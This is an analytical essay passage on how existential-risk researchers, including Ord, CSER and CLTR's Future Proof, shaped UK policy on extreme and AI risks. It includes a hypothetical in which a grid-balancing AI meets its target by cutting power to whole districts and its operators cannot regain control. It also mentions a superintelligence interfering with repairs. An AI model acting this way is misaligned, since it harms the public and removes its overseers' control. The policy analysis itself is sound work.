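This is close to Ord's rounded figure of one in six. Without AI, the same calculation gives about 9 per cent, so AI accounts for roughly half the risk. His figure for AI is at the top of the range in the 2015 report on twelve risks.

For natural risks, Ord could use the long survival of the human species, as he and Beckstead had done in 2014. For AI, he started from what he took to be the general view of experts, that there was about an even chance of machines outperforming people at almost every task within a century. He then considered how hard it would be to align such machines. His final figure implies about a one in five chance of an existential catastrophe if people build them:

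1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10

He warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which would put the risk from AI between about 3 and 30 per cent. He had also assumed that people would respond to the dangers. If they carried on as usual, he thought the total risk would be about one in three.

The main objection to such figures is that they measure one person's confidence, and nobody can check them against a record of past events. Ord knew that many people would begin with a tiny probability for such a speculative danger and raise it only in response to hard evidence. He preferred to begin with an overall impression and adjust that. The choice matters a great deal when evidence is weak. In the standard formula for updating a belief:

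odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

Suppose the evidence is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Someone who starts at 10 per cent moves to 25 per cent, while someone who starts at 0.1 per cent moves only to 0.3 per cent. Strong enough evidence would bring their estimates close together, but in 2020 no one had evidence that strong about machines that did not yet exist. Ord's estimate of one in ten therefore helps explain why he gave AI priority, but it gives a sceptic little reason to agree with him.

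Ord's later papers became less careful about the uncertainty in his risk estimates. In his evidence to a House of Lords committee, he described the numbers as "rough personal estimates" and added that other experts would differ. The working paper that followed still calls them rough but omits that warning. It also replaces "estimated" with "calculated" when describing how he reached the total in his book. In the Future of Humanity Institute's announcement of *Future Proof*, he compared humanity's chances to Russian roulette, which made the figure seem much firmer than it was because the odds in Russian roulette are known exactly.

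### A parliamentary group for future generations

The researchers already had allies in Parliament. An all-party parliamentary group is an informal club of MPs and peers interested in a subject. It has no legal powers or public money, but it can hold meetings in Parliament, and outside organisations often pay for its staff. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2017), the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations grew out of research by Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan, members of a Cambridge student society, who had compared how countries represent people who are not yet born. CSER had helped to set up the society and supported the new group.

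The group launched on 22 January 2018 with the Labour MP Daniel Zeichner as chair and 17 other members from both Houses (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2018). Martin Rees, one of those members, gave the opening speech. He complained about short-term policymaking and named biological, cyber and AI risks, according to *New APPG launched to fight for Future Generations* (Hanton, 2018).

Students and volunteers ran the group until March 2019, when Hilton and Baylon became its paid staff. *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) covers the 13 months to June 2021, during which the group spent about £63,500, held 13 events and grew from 80 members to 108. Senior Cabinet Office officials and more than 30 parliamentarians attended the launch of Hilton and Baylon's paper on risk management. The group also held a launch event for *Future Proof*, to which its staff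 had contributed.

Its biggest campaign had little to do with AI. It wanted a law to make governments consider future generations. One of its vice-chairs, Wera Hobhouse, told the Commons in May 2021 that the law would require a long-term plan and a 25-year risk assessment after every election. Geraghty (2020), in *Future Generations Bill is "the start of a movement"*, traces the bill partly to CSER's research, including the students' paper. Peers and backbench MPs introduced versions of the bill, but bills introduced this way rarely become law.

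Brian and Hilton write that the staff drafted some of Hobhouse's words in that debate, which mentioned "risks from future technologies". This is normal for such a group, but it means that finding these ideas in the parliamentary record doesn't show that an MP had reached them independently.

The group and the research shared some funders. By June 2022 the group had received over $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had also supported GovAI, and over $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*. Brian and Hilton claimed one "key policy win" for about every £35,000 spent, but they were writing partly for these donors and admitted that it was very hard to tell which campaigner had caused a policy change.

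### Three lines of defence

The most detailed plan for government was Ord's. He borrowed its structure from private companies, especially in finance.

His first line of defence would be eight small units in government departments, each responsible for one kind of extreme risk or for research and planning on such risks generally. The second would be an Office for Risk Management under a Chief Risk Officer, who could assign a risk to a minister and demand a credible plan for it. The third would be a National Extreme Risks Institute outside government, which would audit the plans and advise the Chief Risk Officer. In the version he sent to the Lords, the central official was a new Deputy National Security Adviser. The change of title suggests that he cared more about having one senior person in charge than about that person's exact place in government.

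The whole structure would employ 48 people and cost £4.12 million a year. Their first projects would cost another £4.14 million a year, more than half of it for AI. Ord priced almost every post, including pension contributions and office space. Officials could use these figures in a budget request even if they disputed his one-in-six estimate.

To see how the lines would work, suppose an electricity company uses an advanced AI system to balance supply and demand at the lowest cost. The system performs well in tests, but during an unusual cold spell it meets its target by cutting off whole districts, and the operators can't regain control quickly.

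In the first line, the AI Risk Unit in the business department should have noticed that companies were beginning to use such systems and found experts who could judge them. A separate unit for the electrical grid would plan how engineers could run the network by hand. The minister responsible would have to answer for both.

Without a second line, each unit might assume that the other was dealing with the problem. The Chief Risk Officer would decide who was responsible for it and whether the plan was good enough. Ord wanted this office to rate the country's vulnerability as well as the likelihood of a disaster, by considering existing protections, the extent to which the threat came from outside, and how fast the harm would arrive. If the system could cause a blackout in minutes, a plan that began with a meeting of officials would be too slow to pass the assessment.

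In the third line, the institute's AI expert would look for mistakes that everyone inside government had made. The institute's staff might act out the failure in a red-team exercise and discover that several electricity companies rented the same system, so they could all fail at once. The institute would then recommend a remedy, and the Chief Risk Officer would have to make sure the departments carried it out.

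This would be better than having nobody in charge, but it has serious limits. The three lines would hold officials to account, not AI developers, and none could order a company to switch off its system. The business department was also responsible for helping British technology companies grow, so it might not want to find that their products were dangerous. Nobody can run the country by hand after losing control of a superintelligence. The only useful plan for that danger is prevention, which depends on research and on agreements with companies and other states.

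The three lines themselves included only five posts dedicated to AI: three in the unit, one with the Chief Risk Officer and one at the institute. Funding for the first projects would pay for at least 22 more, including 16 in new AI roles across government. The institute's AI expert would earn £49,700, while the leading AI companies paid experienced researchers several times as much. Ord told the Lords that about 20 people were interested in working for the new bodies and that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million. This could have made the plan cheaper and faster to start, but the institute would have been less independent if the people who proposed it, and their donors, had ended up running it.

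The three lines of defence model also had a worse record in finance than Ord's description of it as best practice implies. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated British banks after the financial crisis, concluded in 2013 that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities had become blurred, and risk officers had lacked the standing to challenge the people making money. Ord addressed that problem by insisting on a very senior officer with strong political support. But a prime minister who lost interest could withdraw that support without changing the structure.

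### *Future Proof*: the authors, ratings and costs

*Future Proof* combined this structure with proposals on particular risks. CLTR published it in June 2021, a few months before the government was due to set departmental budgets. Ord wrote it with CLTR's founders, Mercer and Dannreuther. Cassidy Nelson, Gregory Lewis and Piers Millett of FHI contributed the biosecurity chapter. Jess Whittlestone of CSER, Jade Leung of OpenAI and Markus Anderljung of GovAI contributed the AI chapter. Hilton and Haydn Belfield, both of CSER, covered risk management and research funding.

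Seven public figures praised the report in its opening pages, including former ministers whose opinions an official might respect. At least three were insiders. Rees had co-founded CSER, Des Browne was a visiting researcher there, and Hobhouse was a vice-chair of the parliamentary group.

Ord and colleagues left out climate change and nuclear security as separate subjects because governments already paid them more attention. They rated the government's attention to the other subjects by colour. Green meant that a risk already received extensive attention, amber that it received some, and red that officials almost entirely neglected it:

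| Subject | Rating |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Amber/red |
| AI | Amber |
| Risk management | Amber |
| Research on extreme risks | Green/amber |

British officials use the same colours to report on their own projects, so the table was easy to understand. But the authors didn't explain how they scored each subject, and the ratings don't always match the text. Research received the best rating although they called it significantly underfunded. On AI, they credited the government with creating several new bodies but complained that it spent very little on understanding the full range of dangers that worried safety researchers. This might have justified a red rating, but they gave a more tactful amber, and ministers may be readier to listen to people who acknowledge what they have already done.

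The yearly costs in the report's summary add up to £53.4 million, excluding a single £3 million prize for technology to identify new diseases. About two-thirds of this, £35 million, would buy computing power for academics. The £8.3 million for the three lines of defence appears to include several projects that the summary also lists separately, so the real total was probably nearer £50 million. The science writer Chivers (2021) reported a total of less than £50 million and noted that the pandemic had already cost Britain about 6,000 times as much.

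That comparison suggests a simple test. Forecasts of the government's deficit for 2020–21 had risen by £339 billion after Covid-19 arrived. If the measures cost £50 million a year, the reduction in the yearly chance of another such loss that would pay for them is:

£50 million ÷ £339 billion = 0.00015, or about 1 in 6,800

This is a much better argument to put to a treasury than the 2015 report's argument from infinite impact, because it uses a loss Britain had just suffered and doesn't depend on the value of future generations. But the authors didn't estimate how much their measures would reduce the risk. The calculation also covers the whole package of measures, so good proposals on disease could make weak ones on AI look worthwhile.

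Some of the individual cost estimates are doubtful too. Ord's working paper put the cost of a new authority to supervise military software at £538,000 a year, enough for six officials. *Future Proof* puts the cost of the same authority at £5 million. It gives no total for additional research on AI safety, the proposal closest to its authors' original worry.

### The five recommendations on AI

*Future Proof* divides the dangers of AI into misuse, accidents and structural risks, such as mass unemployment or a few companies gaining too much power. It devotes only a few sentences to human-level AI. It cites 2040 as the median date in a survey of scientists, but doesn't explain that this was probably the date by which they saw only an even chance of human-level AI.

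Each of the five recommendations can be connected with a larger worry, although the authors mostly justified them in more familiar terms:

| Recommendation | Yearly cost | Larger worry |
|---|---|---|
| Track progress in AI | £600,000 | Dangerous abilities could arrive before governments notice |
| Bring technical experts into government | £1.5 million | Officials couldn't judge whether an advanced system was safe |
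| Keep AI out of nuclear command and control | None given | A mistake by a machine could start a nuclear war |
| Stress-test AI systems throughout their use | £200,000 | A system that passed its first tests could later behave differently |
| Change the definition of autonomous weapons | None given | States could build weapons that people can't control before agreeing on rules |

To track progress, the government would set up a new body or expand an existing one, and fund forecasting research. Ord's earlier costing allowed for six experts. They would follow computing power, the movement of skilled people and the use of AI across the economy. Much of this information would be useful both to a minister interested only in jobs and to somebody worried about superintelligence.

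The plan for expertise was modelled on TechCongress, an American programme that places technologists in Congress. It proposed placing experts in Parliament, the civil service and departments such as the Home Office, and offering existing officials scholarships like those the Treasury already provided for economics. Almost everything else depended on this expertise, since a government without technical staff can't check what a developer tells it.

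Ord and colleagues asked the Ministry of Defence to find a way to promise credibly that it wouldn't put AI into nuclear command, control and communications, then to make the promise and encourage other countries to do the same. In 1983 Soviet warning computers signalled an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A system that acted on such a warning by itself might leave no time for that judgement. The promise would cost almost nothing, but it would be hard to verify, since no nuclear power would let its rivals inspect this software. Ord and colleagues also wanted Britain to avoid cyber operations against other countries' nuclear command systems.

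Stress-testing would start during a system's development and continue until its retirement. Friendly hackers would attack the system, deceive its users and put it in situations designed to make it fail. The authors stressed that testers need an incentive to report problems, because people who have bought or built a system usually prefer to hear that it works. The £200,000 budget would pay for only two officials, who could organise tests but not carry out many.

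Under the ministry's definition, an autonomous system had to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Ord and colleagues thought this meant almost human-level intelligence, which no weapon in development had. Even the Kargu-2 drone used in Libya would not have counted. Britain could therefore discuss banning autonomous weapons without considering any existing weapon. Other countries used broader definitions, and the difference made international negotiations harder.

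The authors covered alignment in a different chapter, recommending research on how to give a system the right objectives, make it reliable in unfamiliar situations, understand how it works and provide assurance that it is safe. They argued that this would also make Britain more competitive, because other countries and companies would want safe AI. Belfield and Tildy Stokes, a co-founder of the parliamentary group, used the pandemic to make the same case in *Boosting R&D spending on extreme risks will make Britain safer*. They argued that past research had enabled Oxford to produce a Covid-19 vaccine quickly, so Britain should pay for AI safety research before it needed the results. The comparison supports starting research early, but vaccine researchers in 2020 had methods that already worked against other diseases, while nobody knew how to align a superintelligence.

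*Future Proof* proposed changing an accounting rule to reflect the moral importance of future generations. The Treasury discounts future costs and benefits at 3.5 per cent a year, a rate that falls in later decades, so £100 of benefit in 100 years counts as about £5 today. Part of the discount exists only because people prefer to have things sooner, and the proposal was to remove that part. Officials could make the change without mentioning extinction, and it would affect spending on flood defences as well as on AI.

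### Measuring AI as governments measure inflation

Two months later, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) developed the first of these recommendations. Jack Clark had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. He and Whittlestone thought AI kept surprising governments because governments learned about it through occasional expert meetings instead of regularly collecting figures, as they do for inflation and road traffic.

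They distinguished between measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring, which repeats the measurement so that officials can see changes. Governments would measure two kinds of thing:

- For AI already in use, they would test whether systems were reliable or biased, record cases of harm and follow which industries were adopting them.
- For new abilities, they would count research papers, follow scores on standard tests and assess how close a technology was to practical use. They would also track who controlled the computing power, data and skilled people.

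Whittlestone and Clark's main example was facial recognition. In 2018 a project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems made many more mistakes with some groups of people than with others, and IBM responded by improving its software. The following year the American standards agency, NIST, tested more than a hundred systems and published about 1,200 pages of additional analysis. Both projects tested the software at a single point in time, but companies change it constantly. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously, to show whether a new version had become worse and give companies a reason to fix problems before the next result.

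The same figures could warn of larger dangers. If tools for cyberattack were improving faster than tools for defence, for example, a government could pay for more work on defence. Whittlestone and Clark also cited research on "scaling laws", which describe how AI improves as developers use more computing power. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that, for language models, the relationship was roughly:

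error = constant × (computing power)^−0.05

Ten times as much computing power therefore reduces the error by about 11 per cent, where the error measures how badly a model predicts the next word. This makes progress partly predictable, but the formula doesn't show when a model will be able to write a convincing scam or help design a weapon, which is what an official would most like to know.

A more serious weakness was that the scheme would reveal little about a model that a company had trained but not yet released. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test products as an ordinary customer could, and specifically rejected privileged access to companies' internal work. This made the scheme cheaper, and easier for companies, including Clark's own, to accept. Five years later, *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for laws requiring developers to report their systems' abilities, incidents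 and stocks of hardware, and for protection for whistleblowers. It warns that a company might otherwise build a catastrophically dangerous model without any official knowing that it existed.

### CSER's reply to the resilience consultation

In July 2021 the government asked the public for evidence on its planned National Resilience Strategy. In its consultation paper, it recognised existential risks as a category but suggested that some were so unlikely that it might "not be practicable" to plan for them. In CSER's response of 27 September, *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) argued that this position was untenable.

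They argued first that a small probability doesn't make planning pointless. The American and European space agencies prepare for asteroids although a catastrophic impact this century is extremely unlikely. They also pointed out that small yearly risks accumulate. One model put the chance of nuclear war as high as 1.17 per cent a year, and over a lifetime of 77 years that becomes:

1 − 0.9883^77 = about 0.6, or 60 per cent

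This calculation is an effective reply to an official who dismisses all very large disasters as improbable, and it gives a good reason to prepare for global catastrophes. It is weaker on existential risk, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. Ord estimated that nuclear war had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century. The calculation therefore does little to answer the government's doubt about planning for extinction.

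On AI, Maas and colleagues repeated earlier proposals. They wanted better ways for developers of AI in critical infrastructure to prove their claims, as Brundage and colleagues had suggested in 2020. They also wanted the government to monitor AI progress, buy military AI more carefully and change its definition of autonomous weapons. All three documents of 2021 recommended monitoring, but some of the same people worked on each. Whittlestone and Belfield had worked on both *Future Proof* and this reply.

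CSER's general approach differed from Ord's. He assigned responsibility for each danger, while Maas and colleagues put more emphasis on the weaknesses that turn different dangers into disasters. In the electricity network example, a country that can restore power quickly suffers less whether the cause is a badly designed AI, a solar storm or a cyberattack. Planners can work on restoring power faster without agreeing on how likely any of these causes is. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, though it would help little against a superintelligence that could interfere with the repairs.

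The consultation paper had also given CSER and FHI (which closed less than three years later) an "important role" in watching for changes in the likelihood of existential risks. Maas and colleagues asked what sort of reports the government wanted, and what it would do if one of the institutes warned that a risk had suddenly risen.

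## What governments took up, and how far the reports caused it

The British government declared in September 2021 that it took the risk of non-aligned AGI seriously. *Future Proof* had come out three months earlier, and supporters of its publisher, CLTR, cite the declaration as proof that the report influenced policy at the highest level. Britain has since set up an institute to test advanced AI, added AI to its public list of risks and promised to keep people in control of its nuclear weapons. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge had proposed something like each of these, but so had other people, and after 2022 ministers had new reasons to worry about AI.

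### A passage about AGI in a plan for growth

The declaration takes up less than a page of the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), a ten-year plan concerned mostly with skills, investment and economic growth. Ministers wrote that the government "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, and they gave officials some work to do about it:

- The Office for AI, a unit shared by the business and digital departments, would coordinate the assessment of long-term AI safety across government. This would include evaluating the government's technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure.
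- The government would monitor progress in AI more precisely and quickly.
- Officials would work with defence and security staff and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

The timetable allowed six months for setting up horizon-scanning on AI safety, but scheduled the work on catastrophic risks for the next year and beyond. The passage gave no budget for this work and placed no new duty on AI developers. It was close to what Beckstead and Ord had requested in 2014, which was more research and better monitoring for risks.

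Ministers also seem to have worried about sounding foolish. Earlier in the strategy, they recalled that the promises of AI had remained "about 20 years away" since the 1950s, and they said their first concern was existing systems. But they called it critical to take the possibility of AGI seriously and to steer the technology in a "human-aligned direction". Few governments had written anything similar by 2021.

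Kazim, Almeida and colleagues (2021), in *Innovation and opportunity*, thought that readers could treat the strategy primarily as a "signalling" document. This fits the AGI passage, in which the government signalled to researchers and companies that the subject was respectable but committed itself to very little. The government was also slow to keep firmer promises. It had planned to publish a white paper on AI regulation in early 2022 but did not do so until March 2023.

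### The Lords committee on extreme risks

In October 2020 the House of Lords appointed a committee to examine how Britain plans for disasters. Its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, came out in December 2021, a year after the committee began hearing witnesses. Piers Millett and Cassidy Nelson of FHI and Simon Beard of CSER gave oral evidence, and Ord and CSER sent written submissions.

Three of the committee's twelve members declared ties to CSER. Rees had co-founded it, and Browne and Triesman were visiting researchers. When the Lords debated the report in *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, the minister replying for the government, Neville-Rolfe (2023), described it as "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" by Rees. He had therefore helped to bring about an inquiry that took evidence from his own centre. The committee's citations of CSER show that the centre had good access to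 Parliament, but they are poor evidence that it persuaded anyone new.

The peers used the researchers' evidence mainly on subjects other than AI. They cited Nelson on the technology for making biological weapons, CSER on the need for international agreements and Beard on the "hype" about attempts to predict the future. They held one session on AI, but the report has no case study of it, although it has case studies of climate change, solar storms, a volcanic eruption and a damaged reservoir. The peers wrote that four witnesses from the AI session supported international efforts on AI, but the footnote names Millett, who had appeared at a different session. This error is minor, but similar ones could distort a measure of influence based on citation counts.

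The peers used "extreme risk" more broadly than CLTR had. Their definition covered national and regional events as well as global ones, provided they did widespread damage and prevented the government from meeting its strategic objectives. A reader could so agree with nearly everything in the report without having an opinion on superintelligence.

The committee's main proposal closely resembles Ord's three lines of defence. The committee wanted an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, independent of ministers and led by a Government Chief Risk Officer, to set standards and audit departments' plans. This office would combine the supervision and outside checks that Ord had wanted to keep separate. The committee also asked officials to assess risks over five years instead of two, and to add a 15-year assessment for slow or unlikely dangers.

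The passage proposing the office doesn't cite Ord. The peers credited other witnesses, including the statistician David Spiegelhalter and Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet minister. Letwin argued that a minister for resilience would fail because they would be too junior to make a chancellor spend money on something that wasn't happening. In his evidence, Ord had used a different title for the central official. *Future Proof* does use the title Chief Risk Officer, but it is also common in large companies, so the peers could have found it in many other places.

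The UK government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) agreed with the "spirit" of the report. Ten months later, Rees told the Lords that people were still "in denial" about many newly emerging threats (*Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023).

### The United Nations

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, published *Our Common Agenda* in the same month as the British AI strategy. He called for work to define and identify extreme, catastrophic and existential risks. He proposed a UN report on global risks every five years, an emergency platform to bring governments and others together during a worldwide crisis, and a special envoy for future generations. He also wanted countries to regulate AI so that it reflected shared values.

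Some of this resembles the 2017 report for Finland, which suggested further UN reports and officials to represent future generations. Ord wrote for the UN's *Human Development Report* in 2020, so the researchers had a route to UN officials. But a Secretary-General's report discussed a high commissioner for future generations in 2013, before any of the Oxford and Cambridge documents. Member states also asked Guterres for recommendations in 2020, during the pandemic.

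In September 2024 member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, in which they only noted the proposal for an envoy. They also agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular international discussion of AI governance, and the General Assembly set the terms for both in August 2025. The UN did pay attention to existential risk, as the researchers had wanted, but the 2017 report had warned that attention might not make anyone safer.

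### What became of four proposals

The clearest way to compare the proposals with later policy is to separate the parts that governments adopted from those they left out:

| Proposal | Main official step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A central official responsible for risk | Head of Resilience in the Cabinet Office, 2022 | Adopted in part |
| An independent body to audit risk plans | None in the action plan of July 2025 | Not adopted |
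| AI in the National Risk Register | Entry as a "chronic risk", 2023 | Adopted in part |
| No AI in nuclear command and control | Promise of human political control, 2022 | Adopted in part |
| State capacity to monitor and test AI | Taskforce and institute, 2023 | Adopted |

**Central risk function**

Before publishing its Resilience Framework in December 2022, the government had split the Civil Contingencies Secretariat into a team for immediate crises and a Resilience Directorate for long-term preparation. The split addressed part of Ord's complaint, because urgent events would no longer take up all the planners' time. The framework added a Head of Resilience and promised an annual statement to Parliament. But the Head of Resilience was an official inside the Cabinet Office, without the independence the Lords had wanted or the power over departments Ord had proposed.

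In July 2024 the public inquiry into Covid-19 recommended an independent statutory body to assess the UK's preparedness. The government's Resilience Action Plan of July 2025 didn't create one. It kept the system of giving each risk a lead department, which Ord and the Lords had both criticised.

In the August 2023 edition of the National Risk Register, officials listed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing problem that wears down the economy, society or security. For acute risks, such as floods or terrorist attacks, officials describe a reasonable worst case, score its likelihood and impact, and place it on a chart that emergency planners use. AI got only a short passage, which mentioned disinformation and the loss of economic competitiveness if the country handled the technology badly. The register had no scenario in which an AI system escaped human control, so planners did not have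 to prepare for one.

Officials also changed the register's method, and now assess accidents and natural hazards over five years, but still assess deliberate attacks over two. This is close to what the Lords recommended, but the Royal Academy of Engineering had reviewed the method for the government at about the same time, so the Lords' recommendation may not have caused the change. The 2023 edition also disclosed much more of the classified assessment than earlier editions, as the Lords had asked.

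In its June 2022 AI strategy, the Ministry of Defence promised to keep British nuclear weapons under human political control, regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. Britain, France and the United States made a similar promise that summer in a paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and called it long-standing policy. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

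*Future Proof* had asked for a broader promise to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications altogether. The British promise allowed software to interpret radar signals, judge whether an attack was under way and recommend a response, as long as a politician made the decision. If Petrov's computers had done all this in 1983, he might have had little reason to doubt them. A leader with a few minutes to decide might accept the software's recommendation.

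In March 2021, three months before *Future Proof*, an official American commission on AI and national security had already recommended that the United States publicly affirm human control and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. British defence officials would have been much more likely to follow an American commission than a London think tank.

The proposal that the government adopted most fully was to test and monitor AI. In April 2023 it announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large systems behind products such as ChatGPT, with £100 million of initial funding. That was 125 times the annual total that *Future Proof* had requested, which was £600,000 to track AI and £200,000 to stress-test it. In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

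The institute also works more closely with the companies than Whittlestone and Clark had suggested, since it examines some models before release. But it needs the companies' consent to do this, because the government has paid for the expertise that the researchers said it lacked without giving the institute legal power to require access.

### Four grades of evidence

A proposal followed by a similar policy may have caused it, or both may have had the same cause. Public evidence on this comes in roughly four grades, from weak to strong. Here is how *Future Proof* does on each, as the source of the AGI passage:

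| Evidence | What it can show | *Future Proof* and the AGI passage |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Officials had a chance to hear the idea | Yes, through CLTR's founders and contributors |
| Citation | Somebody used the document | None |
| Matching content or wording | Officials used the same ideas | A close match on three points |
| An official's own testimony | An official says the document mattered | None known from the drafters |

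Access is the weakest evidence of influence because officials meet many people whose advice they ignore. The Finnish project's meetings in Helsinki gave it unusually good access, but outsiders can't trace any change in Finnish AI policy to them. CLTR's founders were former officials who knew how to approach a department, which makes it plausible that somebody at the Office for AI saw *Future Proof* but doesn't show that anybody did.

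None of the 54 footnotes in the online version of the UK government's *National AI Strategy* cites *Future Proof*. Three of them support the discussion of AGI and long-term safety, and they cite Russell's book *Human Compatible*, a paper by the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Dafoe and Russell's 2016 magazine article. The strategy therefore cites Dafoe, one of the network's leading figures, but none of the costed proposals that the researchers had since written for officials.

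The best evidence for CLTR's supporters is the overlap between the strategy and *Future Proof*. The strategy's tasks include monitoring AI progress, evaluating technical expertise in government and assessing research infrastructure. *Future Proof* had recommended tracking progress, hiring technical experts and buying computing power for academics. The strategy also uses CLTR's preferred term, "extreme risks", when it discusses AGI. The wording isn't identical, however, as the government wrote "non-aligned" where Ord had written "unaligned" in his evidence to the Lords.

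The difficulty is that Ord's evidence to the Lords and Whittlestone and Clark's paper contained many of the same ideas. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the match would have an 80 per cent chance of appearing if officials had worked from *Future Proof*, a 60 per cent chance if they had relied on other papers or conversations with the same researchers, and a 5 per cent chance if they had no contact with the network at all. The strength of the evidence is then:

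*Future Proof* against no contact: 80% ÷ 5% = 16

*Future Proof* against the network's other work: 80% ÷ 60% = 1.3

Given these numbers, the match is good evidence that the network influenced the passage, but almost no evidence about which document influenced it. The supporters' claim conflates the network's influence with that of a particular document.

An official's testimony can settle whether a report caused a policy, if it is about that policy. Neville-Rolfe's remark about Rees is unusually clear, but it concerns a parliamentary report, not government policy. The Paymaster General's praise for *Future Proof* shows that a minister knew of it, but her work was on resilience, and officials in another department wrote the AI strategy. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, quoted *The Precipice* at the United Nations on 22 September 2021, the day the government published the AI strategy, but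 his speech was about climate change.

Researchers from this network therefore probably influenced the AGI passage, possibly through *Future Proof*. The public evidence does not establish that the report was the cause. Drafts or emails from the Office for AI might settle the question, as might an interview with whoever wrote the passage.

### The pandemic, ChatGPT and the companies

Covid-19 explains much of the new interest in resilience. The Lords debate opened with the government's low estimate of deaths from a coronavirus, which had by then killed 211,000 people in Britain (Hansard, 2023). After a failure on that scale, Parliament would probably have examined risk planning even if CSER had never existed. The public inquiry reached a recommendation similar to that of the Lords by studying the pandemic, without needing an argument about AI.

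The pandemic can't easily explain why ministers mentioned non-aligned AGI in an economic plan. Neither can ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, fourteen months after the strategy. Because the most obvious alternative explanations are weak, the passage is the network's best claim to have changed an official text.

Officials could also have come across AGI through other sources. The UK government thanked its AI Council, a group of outside experts, for a central role in gathering evidence for the strategy. The council had published 16 recommendations that January, the main one being that Britain should have a national AI strategy. DeepMind, whose founders had always said they wanted to build AGI, was based in London, and the strategy devoted a full box to its success in predicting the shapes of proteins. Some of these sources had ties to the researchers, so they were not wholly separate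 causes.

The British government paid more attention to existential risk from AI over the course of 2023. Its March white paper on regulation mentioned existential risk from AGI only in passing, as an example of an unlikely but high-impact danger. When ministers announced the taskforce in April, they emphasised developing Britain's own ability in foundation models as well as making them safe. On 24 May Rishi Sunak, by then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and the statement afterwards referred to "existential threats". Six days later all three signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In June Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just published a long warning about AGI in the Financial Times, to lead the taskforce. The AI Safety Institute followed in November.

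The government made little visible progress on AGI in the eighteen months between the AI strategy and the white paper. It then created a well-funded institution in seven months, after millions of people had used ChatGPT and the heads of the leading companies had told the prime minister that their products might be dangerous. The reports had been available throughout, so something else must explain the timing. The budget's size also suggests that ministers weren't using *Future Proof*'s costings.

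The reports may still have affected what ministers did once they had decided to act. The political scientist John Kingdon observed that proposals often wait years until a crisis makes politicians want one, and that politicians then tend to choose from what specialists have already prepared. By 2023 officials could find worked-out arguments for testing models, hiring technical staff and measuring computing power. Without these arguments, they might have spent the £100 million building a British rival to ChatGPT, which some people wanted at the time. This account of the reports' influence is a reasonable guess. The United States announced its own AI safety institute in the same week as Britain, which suggests that a government could set one up without *Future Proof*, although American officials were also hearing from people with similar views.

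### Authors who went into government

In October 2023 the taskforce announced that Jade Leung, who had contributed to the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, was joining. Her current government posts let her put into practice the kind of testing she recommended in 2021.

Sunak had announced the taskforce six months before she joined it, so she didn't cause its creation. She may well have affected which dangers it studied and how it tested for them, but it is hard to separate the chapter's influence from her own.

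Markus Anderljung, another contributor to that chapter, was seconded to the Cabinet Office as a policy specialist, according to his GovAI biography. This is another example of the route Sandberg described for FHI's junior researchers. The biography doesn't connect him with any particular document, and the Cabinet Office did not write the AI strategy.

The network may have its most lasting effect on government through the people who go to work there. This effect is also the hardest to assess, because civil servants don't sign their advice. An adviser can talk a minister out of a bad idea without leaving any record, whereas a minister's rejection of a published report is recorded.

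### Critics of the network

Some of the sharpest criticism came from the institutes' own researchers. In *Democratising Risk* (December 2021), Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER argued that a small group with similar values had too much control over how people study and define existential risk. They pointed out that nobody can say what counts as a permanent loss of humanity's potential without deciding what a good future would be. In much of the early literature, a good future meant advanced technology and enormous numbers of people. Most of the world had never agreed to this, but it affected which dangers the researchers studied and what they told governments.

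Cremer and Kemp also thought the approach could lead to harmful remedies. If the loss of the future is almost infinitely bad, even extreme measures can look justified, and Bostrom had discussed worldwide surveillance as a possible way to prevent catastrophe. They wanted researchers to separate the study of human extinction from moral theories about it, use a wider range of methods, and let ordinary citizens deliberate about which risks to accept. Cremer wrote that some colleagues had tried to stop them publishing and warned that they might lose funding. Her account, if accurate, supports their argument about the field's dependence on a few donors, but outsiders can't check it because the conversations were private.

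Ord had already answered part of this in *The Precipice*, where he argued that people with very different values could want to prevent extinction. They might want this out of concern for people alive now, loyalty to past generations or respect for civilisation's achievements, without believing that humanity should fill the galaxy. The British texts support his argument. Ministers and peers justified planning for extreme risks by appealing to national security, lives and money, without relying on a theory about the distant future.

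But Ord's answer doesn't address who chooses the risks. In *Future Proof*, a few people from connected organisations selected the subjects, rated the government's work on them and proposed new posts. Some people they knew were interested in filling those posts. The Lords inquiry was more open. Its 85 witnesses included local emergency planners, charities, insurers and three novelists, and the peers gave more space to volunteers than to AI. A public inquiry with such a range of witnesses is one reply to Cremer and Kemp's demand for democracy, although the witnesses were mostly professionals and the members of the Lords are unelected.

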